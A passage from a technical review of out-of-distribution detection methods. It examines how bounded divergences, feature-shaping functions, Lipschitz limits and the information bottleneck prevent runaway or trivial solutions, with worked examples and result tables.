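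KL can have such a limit too. Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, study the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan form of KL with critics whose slope is at most L. The result is at most KL and at most L times the Wasserstein distance, so it stays finite when the distributions don't overlap, provided their Wasserstein distance is finite. It approaches KL as L grows. For Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and a gap d larger than L, it equals Ld − L²/2. With L = 1, the three gaps in the table give 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5 nats instead of KL's 2, 18 and 50. Pinto and Birmpa suggest starting GAN training with a small L and raising it as the distributions come to overlap, but leave the efficiency of this schedule to further analysis.

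The limit is hard to enforce on a neural network. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou clipped every weight of the critic to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, which they called a terrible method. A wide range makes the critic slow to train, and a narrow one can make its gradients vanish in a deep network. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that switching to Wasserstein distance doesn't make the optimisation convex or guarantee that the network finds the best critic.

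### Why Wasserstein distance needs a limit on scale

Wasserstein distance has no upper limit, which is a problem for a separation objective that maximises it, though not for a GAN, which minimises it. Scaling up the features increases the Wasserstein distance, just as it increases the distance between means. Raising the limit on the critic's slope from 1 to K also multiplies the result by K, as Arjovsky and colleagues note. The designer must therefore limit both the critic's slope and the scale of the features.

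Limiting the range of the feature makes the objective finite, but the best feature may then be crude. Suppose the new feature can be any function of Z with values between 0 and 1. In one dimension, Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. These functions never differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z, and the range has length 1, so the Wasserstein distance cannot exceed that total variation distance. A feature that outputs 1 where the OOD density is higher and 0 elsewhere reaches this limit. For Gaussians with means 0 and 1, the best feature records only whether Z exceeds 0.5. Limiting the steepness of the feature map rules out such jumps, and this constrains the map rather than the critic.

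*WOOD* (2021) also used Wasserstein distance for OOD detection. It included a Wasserstein-based score in a classifier's loss and trained the classifier together with a detector on ID data and auxiliary outliers.

### Margins in energy-based training

A designer can also stop rewarding separation once it reaches a chosen size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, did this with the energy of an input,

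E(x) = −ln Σᵢ e^(fᵢ(x)),

where fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i. A classifier usually gives familiar inputs at least one large logit, so their energy is low. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier with its usual loss plus 0.1 times

E_Q[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_P[max(0, m_out − E(x))²].

The first term penalises ID inputs with energy above the margin m_in, and the second penalises auxiliary outliers with energy below m_out. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. One CIFAR-10 photograph had an energy of −11.19 before fine-tuning, which gives a penalty of 11.81² ≈ 139. An OOD photograph of a house number had an energy of −7.11 and would have a penalty of 2.11² ≈ 4.5. Once the ID energy is below −23 and the OOD energy is above −5, both penalties are zero, and pushing the energies further apart does not reduce them.

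Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between ID and OOD energies. The difference could be stable, but the energies did not settle. Adding the same number to every logit shifts all energies equally without changing their difference or the class probabilities, so the loss does not fix their level. The Donsker–Varadhan critic drifted for the same reason. Two separate margins confine the level to a range, but they don't make the solution unique, because every network that meets both margins has zero penalty.

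The auxiliary outliers came from a large collection of small web images. Fine-tuning lowered the energy score's average FPR95 over six OOD test sets from 33.01% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. An earlier method, which trained the network to give the same outliers equal class probabilities, reached 8.53% and 58.10%, so the outliers alone don't explain the improvement over it. The benefit depended on the test set. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, FPR95 fell from 85.82% to 28.97% on house numbers but only from 79.47% to 64.83% on one set of resized scenes, where the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 21.23%. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so the results don't show how much FPR95 varies between runs.

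### A detector based on total variation

Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, compare several measures directly. They attach a critic to a trained classifier and give it an image and a label, which is the image's class if the image is ID and an extra label if it is OOD. The critic's outputs are limited to between −½ and ½, and it learns to give high outputs to true image-label pairs and low outputs to random pairs. The detection score is the critic's output for the predicted class minus a weighted average of its outputs for all labels.

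They then replaced total variation with other objectives. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over the OOD test sets. Pearson chi-squared is the average of (p/q − 1)² over data from Q, and squared Hellinger distance depends on the difference between √p and √q. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence.

| Objective | Upper limit in general? | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
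| Total variation | Yes | 41.58% | 30.01% |
| Jensen–Shannon | Yes | 52.15% | 40.52% |
| GAN discriminator loss | Yes | 52.44% | 36.25% |
| Squared Hellinger | Yes | 53.03% | 38.09% |
| Reverse KL | No | 51.75% | 37.12% |
| KL, Donsker–Varadhan form | No | 52.92% | 41.78% |
| KL, Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan form | No | 55.24% | 44.73% |
| Pearson chi-squared | No | 92.31% | 82.11% |
| Ordinary ID/OOD classifier | – | 57.59% | 45.62% |

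Total variation performed clearly best on both datasets, while Pearson chi-squared scored close to the 95% expected from guessing on CIFAR-100. But boundedness alone can't explain the ranking. Reverse KL, which has no upper limit, beat JS, which has one, on both datasets, and JS beat the Donsker–Varadhan form of KL by only 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points.

KL is also bounded in this set-up. The KL divergence between true and random pairs is the mutual information between image and label, which cannot exceed the entropy of the label. If half the images are OOD and the 100 CIFAR classes are equally common, this entropy is 3.0 nats. Reverse KL, which did slightly better than KL, is infinite if every image has exactly one correct label, because random pairs include combinations that never occur among true pairs.

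Ma and colleagues give two reasons for preferring total variation. The first is that the logarithm in the Donsker–Varadhan form biases estimates from small batches. However, the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan form has no such logarithm and did worse. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the square of the total variation by half the KL divergence. They take this to mean that total variation is more sensitive, but the inequality only implies that total variation is small whenever KL is small. For well-separated Gaussians, KL is far more sensitive. Ma and colleagues leave a full theoretical explanation to future work.

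Bounding the critic may matter more than bounding the divergence. Total variation is the only divergence in the table whose critic is bounded both above and below. The best critic for JS is ln(2p/(p + q)), up to a constant factor, which is at most ln 2 but falls without limit as p approaches zero. The best critic for Pearson chi-squared is 2(p/q − 1), which equals 398 for a true pair of CIFAR image and class under the same assumptions. A few such pairs could dominate a training batch. One way to test this explanation would be to train the KL objective with its critic's output capped.

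The form of the loss also affects the result. The GAN loss and JS measure the same divergence, up to a constant and a scale factor, yet their results on ImageNet-1k differ by 4.3 percentage points. The two forms of KL differ by 2.3 and 3.0 points. Total variation beats the next best objective by more than these differences, with a lead of 10.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.2 on ImageNet-1k, but the comparison doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

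The results against other detectors depended on the network and the training data. The version without collected outliers makes its OOD examples by cutting ID images into blocks and rearranging them. Its FPR95 was 46.01% with a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 34.16% for the Mahalanobis score and 28.70% for the best competitor. Using collected outliers as well as the rearranged images lowered the FPR95 to 24.93%, compared with 47.58% for a later variant of energy-based training. Much of that gap came from the rearranged images, which the energy method had not used. The FPR95s were 24.93% and 32.50% when both methods used them, and 44.45% and 47.58% when neither did.

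## Limits on the feature map

A bounded measure limits the reward for separation but does not restrict the feature map. The other family of fixes restricts the map itself. A restriction can stop the objective from being increased just by scaling up the features, break ties between maps with the same objective value, or keep the optimal map from merging inputs that the detector later needs to tell apart. Most restrictions do only one or two of these things.

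### Clipping large activations

Feature shaping applies a simple function to each activation of a trained network before computing the detection score. ReAct, a method from 2021, replaces every activation above a threshold c with c:

g(z) = min(z, c).

The usual clipping threshold is the 90th percentile of the ID activations. OOD inputs tend to produce unusually large activations, so clipping lowers the average OOD activation more than the average ID activation.

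Suppose each activation is 1 or 2 on ID data and 0 or 3 on OOD data, with equal probability. Both averages are 1.5. Clipping at 2 turns every 3 into a 2, so the OOD average falls to 1. If the detector's score is the sum of 100 independent activations, it averages 150 on both kinds of data before clipping, and the AUROC is 50%. After clipping, the score averages 150 on ID data and 100 on OOD data, with standard deviations of 5 and 10, and the AUROC is above 99.99%.

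However, clipping removes information. Any single activation was previously enough to tell with certainty which kind of data the input came from, but after clipping, a 2 could come from either kind. The detector still improves because its score is a plain sum, in which the lost information could not be used anyway.

### The best function under an average penalty

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked whether clipping is the best way to widen the gap between the means. They look for the function g that makes the ID average as high as possible relative to the OOD average, while staying close to the original activation. With p and q again the OOD and ID densities, they minimise

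E_Q[(g(Z) − Z)²] − 2λ(E_Q[g(Z)] − E_P[g(Z)]),

where λ is positive and sets the weight on separation. Without the first term there is no finite optimum. If some g has a positive gap, 10g has ten times the gap, and 100g has a hundred times.

With the first term, each value of z can be treated separately. Its contribution to the loss is

(g − z)² q(z) − 2λg(q(z) − p(z)),

which is a quadratic in g. Setting its slope to zero gives

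g*(z) = z + λ(1 − p(z)/q(z)).

The function raises activations that are more common on ID data, by at most λ, and lowers those that are more common on OOD data. It leaves the activation unchanged where the two densities are equal. The penalty limits the solution's scale and also makes it unique wherever q is positive.

For the earlier Gaussian pair, with mean 0 on ID data and 1 on OOD data, the density ratio p/q is e^(z − 0.5). The ID average minus the OOD average starts at −1 and rises to 0.72 with λ = 1. In general, g* increases this difference by λ times the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which is 1.72 here.

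But g* can also merge values that it should keep apart. In this example, it rises until z = 0.5 and then falls, so z = 0 and z = 0.93 both become 0.39, although their density ratios are 0.61 and 1.54. If a detector accepts high values as ID, its AUROC is 24% with the original activation and about 55% with g*. Reversing the sign of the original activation would give 76%. Raising λ brings the ranking under g* closer to that of the likelihood ratio, and the AUROC closer to 76%, but moves the feature further from the activations that the final layer was trained on.

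Even with the penalty, the loss can also have no minimum. The penalty averages over ID data, so it has no effect at values that ID data never takes. If even one OOD input in a million takes such a value, lowering g there widens the gap without limit and adds no penalty. The loss also has no minimum whenever the chi-squared divergence is infinite. For two Gaussians, this happens if the OOD variance is at least twice the ID variance, as in the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Xu and colleagues begin their derivation by assuming that a best function exists.

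Their practical method, VRA, avoids the problem by fixing the form of the function. They estimated g* from histograms of ImageNet and several OOD collections, and found that it suppressed both very low and very high activations. VRA therefore sets activations below α to zero, leaves those between α and β unchanged, and replaces those above β with β. With α = 0, it reduces to ReAct. A variant, VRA+, also adds a constant to activations in the middle range, where g* raises them.

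### A limit on the multipliers

*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same difficulty. It uses the network's largest logit as the detection score, and multiplying all features by a large number widens the average ID–OOD gap in this score without making ID and OOD inputs easier to distinguish.

One method divides the range of activation values into K = 100 intervals and multiplies all activations in interval k by a number θₖ, the kth entry of a vector θ. If a and b are the vectors of the intervals' average contributions to the largest logit on ID and OOD data, the gap after shaping is θ · (a − b). The method maximises this gap with the length of θ fixed at √K, so the best θ points in the same direction as a − b.

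In an example with two intervals, low activations contribute −4 to the logit on ID data and −1 on OOD data, and high activations contribute 10 and 6. The totals are 6 and 5, a gap of 1. The difference a − b is (−3, 4), so the best multipliers are −0.85 and 1.13, which increase the gap to 7.07. The negative multiplier flips the sign of the low activations, as also happened when Zhao and colleagues fitted θ to a real network.

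A vector of ones, which would leave the features unchanged, has length √K. If the score is the largest logit, changing the length would not change the ranking of inputs, apart from the effect of the final layer's constant terms, so the limit only picks one of many equivalent solutions. The length does affect the ranking under the energy score or the maximum softmax probability, so the choice of limit becomes part of the detector.

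Collecting OOD data to estimate b is often impossible, so Zhao and colleagues also tried dropping b and pointing θ along a. This works if b is roughly parallel to a and much shorter. For one collection of nature photographs, b was 0.48 times as long as a and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.97, so a − b was only about 12 degrees from a. For ImageNet-O, a harder collection, the cosine was higher, at 0.99, but b was 0.91 times as long as a. Most of a then cancels in the subtraction, leaving a − b roughly 50 degrees from a. Dropping b lowered the AUROC on ImageNet-O from 70% to 59% but made almost no difference on the other seven collections.

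### Average and pointwise penalties

Mondal and colleagues contrast the average penalty in VRA with the pointwise one used by Zhao and colleagues. The difference is easiest to see by changing only the weights in VRA's loss. If a given change in the activation has the same penalty at every z, however rare that value is, the best function becomes

g(z) = z + λ(q(z) − p(z)).

The table shows how far each penalty lets the activation move for the Gaussian pair, with λ = 1.

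| z | ID values above z | Shift, average penalty | Shift, pointwise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | +0.78 | +0.19 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.39 | +0.16 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.65 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.13% | −11.2 | −0.05 |

The average penalty allows the largest changes where ID data is rarest, which is also where the density ratio is hardest to estimate reliably. The pointwise penalty keeps the shift bounded whenever the densities are bounded.

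The limit used by Zhao and colleagues is pointwise in this sense, because every interval counts equally. With 100 intervals, no multiplier can exceed 10 in size. But the limit applies to the size of the multipliers, not their distance from 1, so it does not prevent information from being lost. If an interval contributes equally on ID data and the training outliers, its best multiplier is zero, which makes all the activations in it identical. VRA's optimal function instead leaves an activation unchanged when its density is the same on both kinds of data. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a separate function of this kind for each coordinate would leave the second coordinate intact, and the later outliers would remain detectable.

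### Capping the scale

When the designer trains the encoder too, there may be no original feature to stay close to. The simplest alternative is to cap the encoder's scale. In the Gaussian example with Z̃ = WZ + noise, the KL divergence rises toward 0.5 nats as |W| grows but never reaches it, so it has no maximum. If |W| is capped at 1, the maximum is 0.25 nats, at W = ±1. If the cap is 10, the maximum is 0.495 nats, at W = ±10.

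The solution is always at the boundary, so the cap determines it. The separation objective gives no basis for choosing a cap of 1 over a cap of 10. Only the ratio of the cap to the noise matters, since multiplying both by 10 leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

A cap on the scale of the features is useful for objectives that grow with scale, such as the distance between means, Wasserstein distance, or KL with a fixed amount of added noise. It has no effect on KL without added noise, because rescaling the features leaves that KL unchanged.

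A fixed feature norm is a cap of this kind. The network divides each feature vector by its length, so every vector lies on a sphere of radius 1. No two features are then more than 2 apart, and with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on each component, the KL divergence cannot exceed 2 nats. But this normalisation discards the vector's length. The features (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so an OOD input that differs from ID data only in the length of its feature vector becomes undetectable.

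### Upper and lower limits on stretching

A Lipschitz limit applies to the differences between features. The two-sided version, called the bi-Lipschitz condition, requires that for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where h is the encoder and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper limit stops runaway scale, because features can't be more than L₂ times as far apart as the inputs. It doesn't stop inputs from merging. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, a constant function satisfies every upper limit. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* goes further: *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) argues that a smaller upper limit concentrates the features around their mean and so makes feature collapse worse.

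The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the feature map multiplies the coordinates by weights w₁ and w₂ between 0 and 1, then adds noise of standard deviation 1 to each. The training outliers differ from ID data only in the first coordinate, so the separation objective sets w₁ to 1 and does not depend on w₂. If training ends with w₂ = 0, the KL divergence for the later outliers is zero. Requiring both weights to be at least 0.5 guarantees at least 2.5 nats, even though the designer has never seen such outliers.

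Every w₂ between 0.5 and 1 still gives the same objective value. Without noise, all encoders that satisfy the lower limit for all inputs have the same D, because each is invertible on its outputs.

### DUQ and SNGP

Two methods from 2020 applied these limits to OOD detection. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class a centroid in feature space and classifies an input as OOD if it is far from every centroid. Training moves features towards the centroid of their own class and away from the others. In practice this caused runaway scale, with the centroids moving further apart every batch until the designers added a penalty on the size of the network's weights.

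To prevent feature collapse, DUQ also sums the input's similarities to all the centroids and penalises the gradient of this sum with respect to the input. If s is the length of this gradient, the penalty is λ(s² − 1)², which is positive when s is either below or above 1. A one-sided penalty, λ max(0, s² − 1), is zero when the sum is constant. On the two interleaved crescents, DUQ with the two-sided penalty was confident only near the training points. It did much worse with the one-sided penalty or with no gradient penalty.

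However, the two-sided penalty does not enforce the lower limit. A function that returns only the first coordinate has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero, yet it gives the same output for inputs that differ only in the second coordinate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say their explanation of why the penalty works is speculative.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which controls the layers directly. SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit how much a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. It applies this to residual layers, which add a correction r(x) to their input x. If r stretches distances by a factor of at most a < 1, the whole layer stretches them by a factor between 1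 − a and 1 + a. SNGP also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process. On the crescents and on a pair of ovals, it was the only deep network in the comparison whose uncertainty resembled that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten residual layers with a = 0.5, the limits are 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so two inputs could become a thousand times closer together. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* notes that SNGP normalises the convolutions but not the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations and can stretch differences by a factor of up to about 12. If such a layer pushes a above 1, the lower limit 1 − a is negative and the guarantee fails. The paper proposes normalising these layers too.

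Both methods also depend on how one measures distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that it is hard to choose a suitable measure for high-dimensional data. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values without changing its content. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a simpler case, a classifier whose label depends only on the first of two inputs. If the second input jumps to 1,000, a detector should flag the change when that input is a medical measurement, but can ignore it when the input is the temperature on a distant planet. A lower limit makes the encoder respond in both cases, which can make classification harder.

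Later experiments with DUQ had mixed results. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to reach reasonable quality with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalisation. Careful tuning then made full training possible, but the results varied widely. With house numbers as OOD data, DUQ scored 88.7 ± 6.3, compared with 89.6 ± 1.6 for another method, DDU.

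*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduces DDU, which keeps spectral normalisation and residual connections but fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both DUQ and DDU and describes DDU's feature map as only approximately bi-Lipschitz. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both limits into the network instead of using DUQ's gradient penalty.

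*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested the effect of the limits. The limits reduced feature collapse, but mostly because of the residual connections. They improved OOD detection on simple tasks and made no significant difference on more complex ones. Training the features to reconstruct the input, another common safeguard, did not prevent collapse. Preserving distances between inputs is therefore not enough for good detection, at least with the distances and networks in use.

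### Rewarding entropy

Another way to keep features from merging is to reward high entropy, so that training spreads them out. A constant output has the worst possible entropy for a continuous feature, minus infinity. The reward also discourages features from collapsing along some directions. Suppose a Gaussian feature has two independent components whose variances add up to 2. Its entropy is 2.84 nats if both variances are 1, but 2.01 nats if they are 1.9 and 0.1. The average-variance penalty proposed by Chong and colleagues would be the same in both cases.

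Entropy also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying a one-dimensional feature by 10 adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of entropy, although the feature carries no more information about the input. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (Kappiyath, Sreelatha et al., 2026) therefore combines an entropy reward with a limit on scale. The method trains an encoder without labels. One loss pulls together the features of two altered versions of the same image, while the entropy reward spreads out the features overall.

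Computing the entropy directly would require the density of the features, which is unknown. The method only needs the gradient of the log-density, called the score (unrelated to a detection score). Kappiyath and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the features and train a second network to predict that noise. Dividing the prediction by the noise's standard deviation and reversing its sign gives an estimate of the score, which points towards denser regions. The encoder then moves features in the opposite direction. Training alternates between the two networks, because the density changes whenever the encoder does.

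As with W, the limit determines the solution. If the features have mean zero and a fixed total variance, entropy is highest for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. If each feature vector has a fixed length, entropy is highest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. Neither solution is unique, because rotating all the features leaves the entropy unchanged.

An entropy reward also conflicts with separation. In the two-coordinate example with added noise, suppose the squares of the two weights sum to 2. Equal weights give a D of 50 nats on the training outliers. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate raises D to 66.7 nats and lowers the entropy of the noisy ID features by only 0.14 nats, so the entropy term would need a large coefficient to keep the second coordinate from shrinking. Kappiyath and colleagues evaluate their features on image classification, including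 corrupted images, so their results don't show whether the method helps OOD detection.

### Trivial solutions in graph prompting

Trivial solutions also arise in methods that never compute a divergence. In *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use a frozen pre-trained network to detect unfamiliar graphs, such as molecules. Using only ID graphs, they train two generators that change the weights of a graph's edges before the network processes it. The first generator is meant to emphasise the edges that reveal the graph's class, so its loss is low when a classifier predicts the right class. The second is meant to emphasise patterns common to all classes, so its loss is low when the classifier gives every class equal probability.

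Optimising these losses directly sometimes gave trivial solutions. For example, the first generator assigned large weights to every edge, which meets the classification objective but doesn't single out any pattern. Yang and colleagues therefore added a term for each generator, based on the Mahalanobis distance, that was intended to push the altered graphs away from the originals. Read literally, the formula doesn't quite match this aim, because it favours features close to a cluster centre. They define their Mahalanobis score as the inverse of the squared distance, so it is high near a centre, and the added term falls as the average score rises.

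Whatever the mechanism, removing the term lowered the AUROC on all three datasets in the comparison. Performance rose and then fell as the term's weight increased from 100 to 100,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small weight doesn't prevent trivial solutions, while a large one draws training away from the patterns that the generators are meant to find.

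## The information bottleneck as regulariser

Clipping, caps and Lipschitz limits restrict the functions a designer may use. The information bottleneck instead penalises the information that the new feature Z̃ carries about the network feature Z, and rewards information about whether the input is ID or OOD. Mondal and colleagues add both terms to the separation objective. In their Gaussian example, the combined loss has a finite optimum where D alone has none. In other cases, the combined loss still has no minimum. Compression also removes any information that isn't needed to distinguish the training outliers from ID data.

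### The bottleneck method

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to compress one variable while keeping its information about another. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain, the problem is to find the random map with the smallest I(Z; Z̃) among those that keep I(Z̃; Y) above a chosen level. In practice, designers usually minimise

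I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y),

where β is the exchange rate between the two kinds of information. With β = 10, a feature may carry up to 10 more nats about Z for each extra nat about Y.

The method is a relaxed version of the search for a minimal sufficient statistic, which for detection is the likelihood ratio. When all the variables take finitely many values, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give an equation that every stationary solution satisfies:

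p(z̃ | z) ∝ p(z̃) exp(−β KL(p(y | z) ‖ p(y | z̃))).

The value z affects the right-hand side only through p(y | z), the probabilities that the input is ID or OOD. Two values of z with the same likelihood ratio have the same p(y | z), so the bottleneck treats them identically.

### The full loss

Mondal and colleagues minimise

L = −D + α [I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y)],

where D is the separation objective and α sets the strength of the regularisation. The term I(Z; Z̃) makes the feature pay for every distinction it preserves, including those that don't help detection. The term I(Z̃; Y) rewards distinctions between ID and OOD inputs, as D does, but can never exceed ln 2.

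In the earlier example with four input categories, merging categories 3 and 4 left D unchanged. The table adds the other terms to show how the terms interact, with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, α = 0.5 and β = 10.

| Groups the feature distinguishes | D | I(Z; Z̃) | I(Z̃; Y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.457 | 1.333 | 0.056 | −0.069 |
| {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | 0.457 | 1.090 | 0.056 | −0.190 |
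| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.416 | 0.647 | 0.051 | −0.346 |
| All four merged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottleneck breaks the tie in favour of merging categories 3 and 4. It also favours merging 1 and 2, which have different likelihood ratios, because the reduction in I(Z; Z̃) outweighs the small loss of separation.

Minimising over every density p(z̃ | z) is an infinite-dimensional problem, so Mondal and colleagues optimise only the mean μ(z) and the standard deviation σ_c(z) of a Gaussian feature. The mean corresponds to the deterministic shaping functions of earlier methods.

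### One coordinate at a time

Mondal and colleagues assume that the components are independent within ID data and within OOD data, so they split the loss into a sum of one-dimensional losses, one for each pair of matching components of Z and Z̃.

The KL terms add up under this assumption, but the mutual-information terms generally don't. If every component tends to be higher on OOD data, the components are correlated across the whole data set, so their information about Y overlaps. A Gaussian component whose ID and OOD means are one standard deviation apart carries about 0.11 nats about Y. The sum for 512 such components is 57 nats, but no feature can carry more than 0.693 nats about a two-valued Y. With β = 10, the split loss therefore greatly overstates the reward for this information.

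At β = 1 the errors cancel. The feature's information about Z consists of its information about Y and its remaining information about Z once Y is known:

I(Z; Z̃) = I(Z̃; Y) + I(Z; Z̃ | Y).

At β = 1 the bottleneck term equals the conditional part, I(Z; Z̃ | Y), and this part does add up across components.

### The gradient algorithm

Mondal and colleagues use the calculus of variations to find how the loss changes when the map sends a little more probability from an input value z to an output value z̃. Let r(z̃) = p(z̃ | 1)/p(z̃ | 0) be the likelihood ratio of the output. Rearranged, their gradient of D is

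[p(z | 1) − p(z | 0)] ln r(z̃) − p(z | 0) r(z̃) − p(z | 1)/r(z̃),

up to a term that depends only on z. For a fixed z, this expression is largest when r(z̃) equals the likelihood ratio of z itself. To increase D, the optimiser therefore moves each z towards outputs that are as typical of OOD data as z is.

The algorithm works on a grid of values of z:

1. Start with μ(z) = z and the same noise level everywhere.
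2. Compute the ID and OOD distributions of the output, each of which is a mixture of Gaussians with one component per grid point.
3. For each grid point, evaluate the gradient of the loss at outputs within at least three standard deviations of μ(z).
4. Combine these values into one gradient for μ(z) and one for σ_c(z), take a small step downhill in both, and return to step 2.

For the mean, step 4 averages the gradient multiplied by the output's distance from μ(z). If outputs above the mean raise the loss and those below it lower the loss, μ(z) decreases. The paper's printed listing omits the minus sign that the derivation puts in front of the gradient of D, so an implementation that followed the listing literally would push the ID and OOD distributions together. The optimisation takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

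The problem isn't convex, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. When D is bounded above, this loss rules out noiseless features wherever μ has a nonzero slope, because I(Z; Z̃) grows without limit as the noise there vanishes. This may explain why σ_c never reached zero in the simulations that Mondal and colleagues report, though they take it as a sign that random features are better than deterministic ones.

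### From OOD densities to shaping functions

The shape of μ depends on the density that the designer assumes for OOD data. Mondal and colleagues keep the ID density Gaussian and try three OOD densities:

| OOD density | Small activations | Large activations, small α | Large activations, large α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with a different mean | μ rises with z | μ falls | μ is flat |
| Laplace | μ is zero, then jumps | μ falls | μ is flat |
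| Inverse Gaussian variant | μ is zero, then jumps | μ falls | μ is flat |

These shapes resemble those of existing methods. ReAct clips large activations, which corresponds to a Gaussian assumption with strong regularisation. The function that Zhao and colleagues fitted falls at large activations, which corresponds to the same assumption with weak regularisation. VRA and ASH, another shaping method, set small activations to zero, which corresponds to OOD densities with heavier tails. Mondal and colleagues conclude that these methods make such assumptions implicitly. However, similar shapes can also follow from other objectives, since VRA's optimal function came from separating means under an average penalty, with no bottleneck.

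The likelihood ratio helps explain why the Laplace assumption suppresses small values. In their example, the ID density is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.66, and the OOD density is Laplace with mean 0 and scale 1. For activations between −0.87 and 0.87, the ratio of OOD to ID density stays between 0.67 and 0.83. This range contains 81% of ID values and 58% of OOD values. Mapping the whole range to one output reduces the divergence D by only about 0.003 from 1.32 nats, so even a mild penalty on I(Z; Z̃) favours merging these values.

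Clipping reduces D far more. The ratio is 11 at z = 2 and more than 1,200 at z = 3, and merging all values beyond 2 in either direction loses about 0.58 nats of D. This fits the finding that suppression appears at every α tested, while clipping appears only when α is large.

When two Gaussians have equal spread, their log-likelihood ratio has no flat region to merge. For means of −0.5 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, it is 4z, which rises steadily. This agrees with the lack of suppression in the Gaussian case, but makes the falling slope of μ harder to explain. When μ rises and then falls, two activations with very different ratios get the same mean output, and only different noise levels can distinguish them. Mondal and colleagues found this shape numerically and do not prove that it is the global optimum.

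The third density is for designers who know nothing about the OOD data. Under it, an activation's distance from the ID mean, measured in standard deviations, follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. With a mean distance of 3.3 and a shape parameter of 15, any activation within one standard deviation of the ID mean is at least about 12 times as likely under the ID density as under this one. The optimised function maps these small values to zero.

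Histograms of real activations only partly support the assumptions. With a ResNet-50, the ID activations resembled the positive half of a Gaussian and the OOD activations the positive half of a Laplace distribution. With a vision transformer, both resembled half-Gaussians but differed in variance, whereas the Gaussian case in the table assumes equal variances and different means. With some other combinations of network and data set, the activations fitted none of the assumed densities.

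For unknown OOD data, Mondal and colleagues replace the optimised function with a seven-parameter piecewise linear one that can imitate all the shapes in the table. For the ResNet-50 in the 2025 paper, the chosen function sets activations below 0.52 to zero, jumps to 0.73, rises with a slope of 0.61 until the activation reaches 1.2, and then falls with a slope of −0.3. None of the eight functions fitted to different networks and data sets clips exactly, because five fall at large activations and three keep rising.

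The theory suggests the family of functions, but these parameters are tuned directly on outliers, without using the bottleneck loss. The 2025 paper picks the parameters with the lowest FPR95 on ID and auxiliary OOD data. The 2026 extension picks those with the highest AUROC after 100 trials, of which the first 80 are random.

### The Gaussian example with the bottleneck

Mondal and colleagues test whether the loss is well-posed on the earlier one-dimensional example, in which Z̃ = WZ + noise and the ID and OOD means of Z are one standard deviation apart. They plot the loss against W but don't solve for the minimum. The solution below is not in the paper but follows directly from the definitions.

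As before, D = W²/(1 + W²). Within either kind of data, WZ has variance W² and the noise has variance 1, so I(Z; Z̃ | Y) = ½ ln(1 + W²). At β = 1 this is the whole bottleneck term, and the loss is

L = −W²/(1 + W²) + (α/2) ln(1 + W²).

As W grows, the first term levels off at −1 while the penalty keeps rising, so very large values of W are no longer attractive. Setting the slope to zero gives

W² = 2/α − 1

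if α is below 2. For α = 0.5, the best |W| is √3 ≈ 1.73, where D is 0.75 nats and the loss is −0.40. The loss is −0.33 at W = 1 and +0.16 at W = 10.

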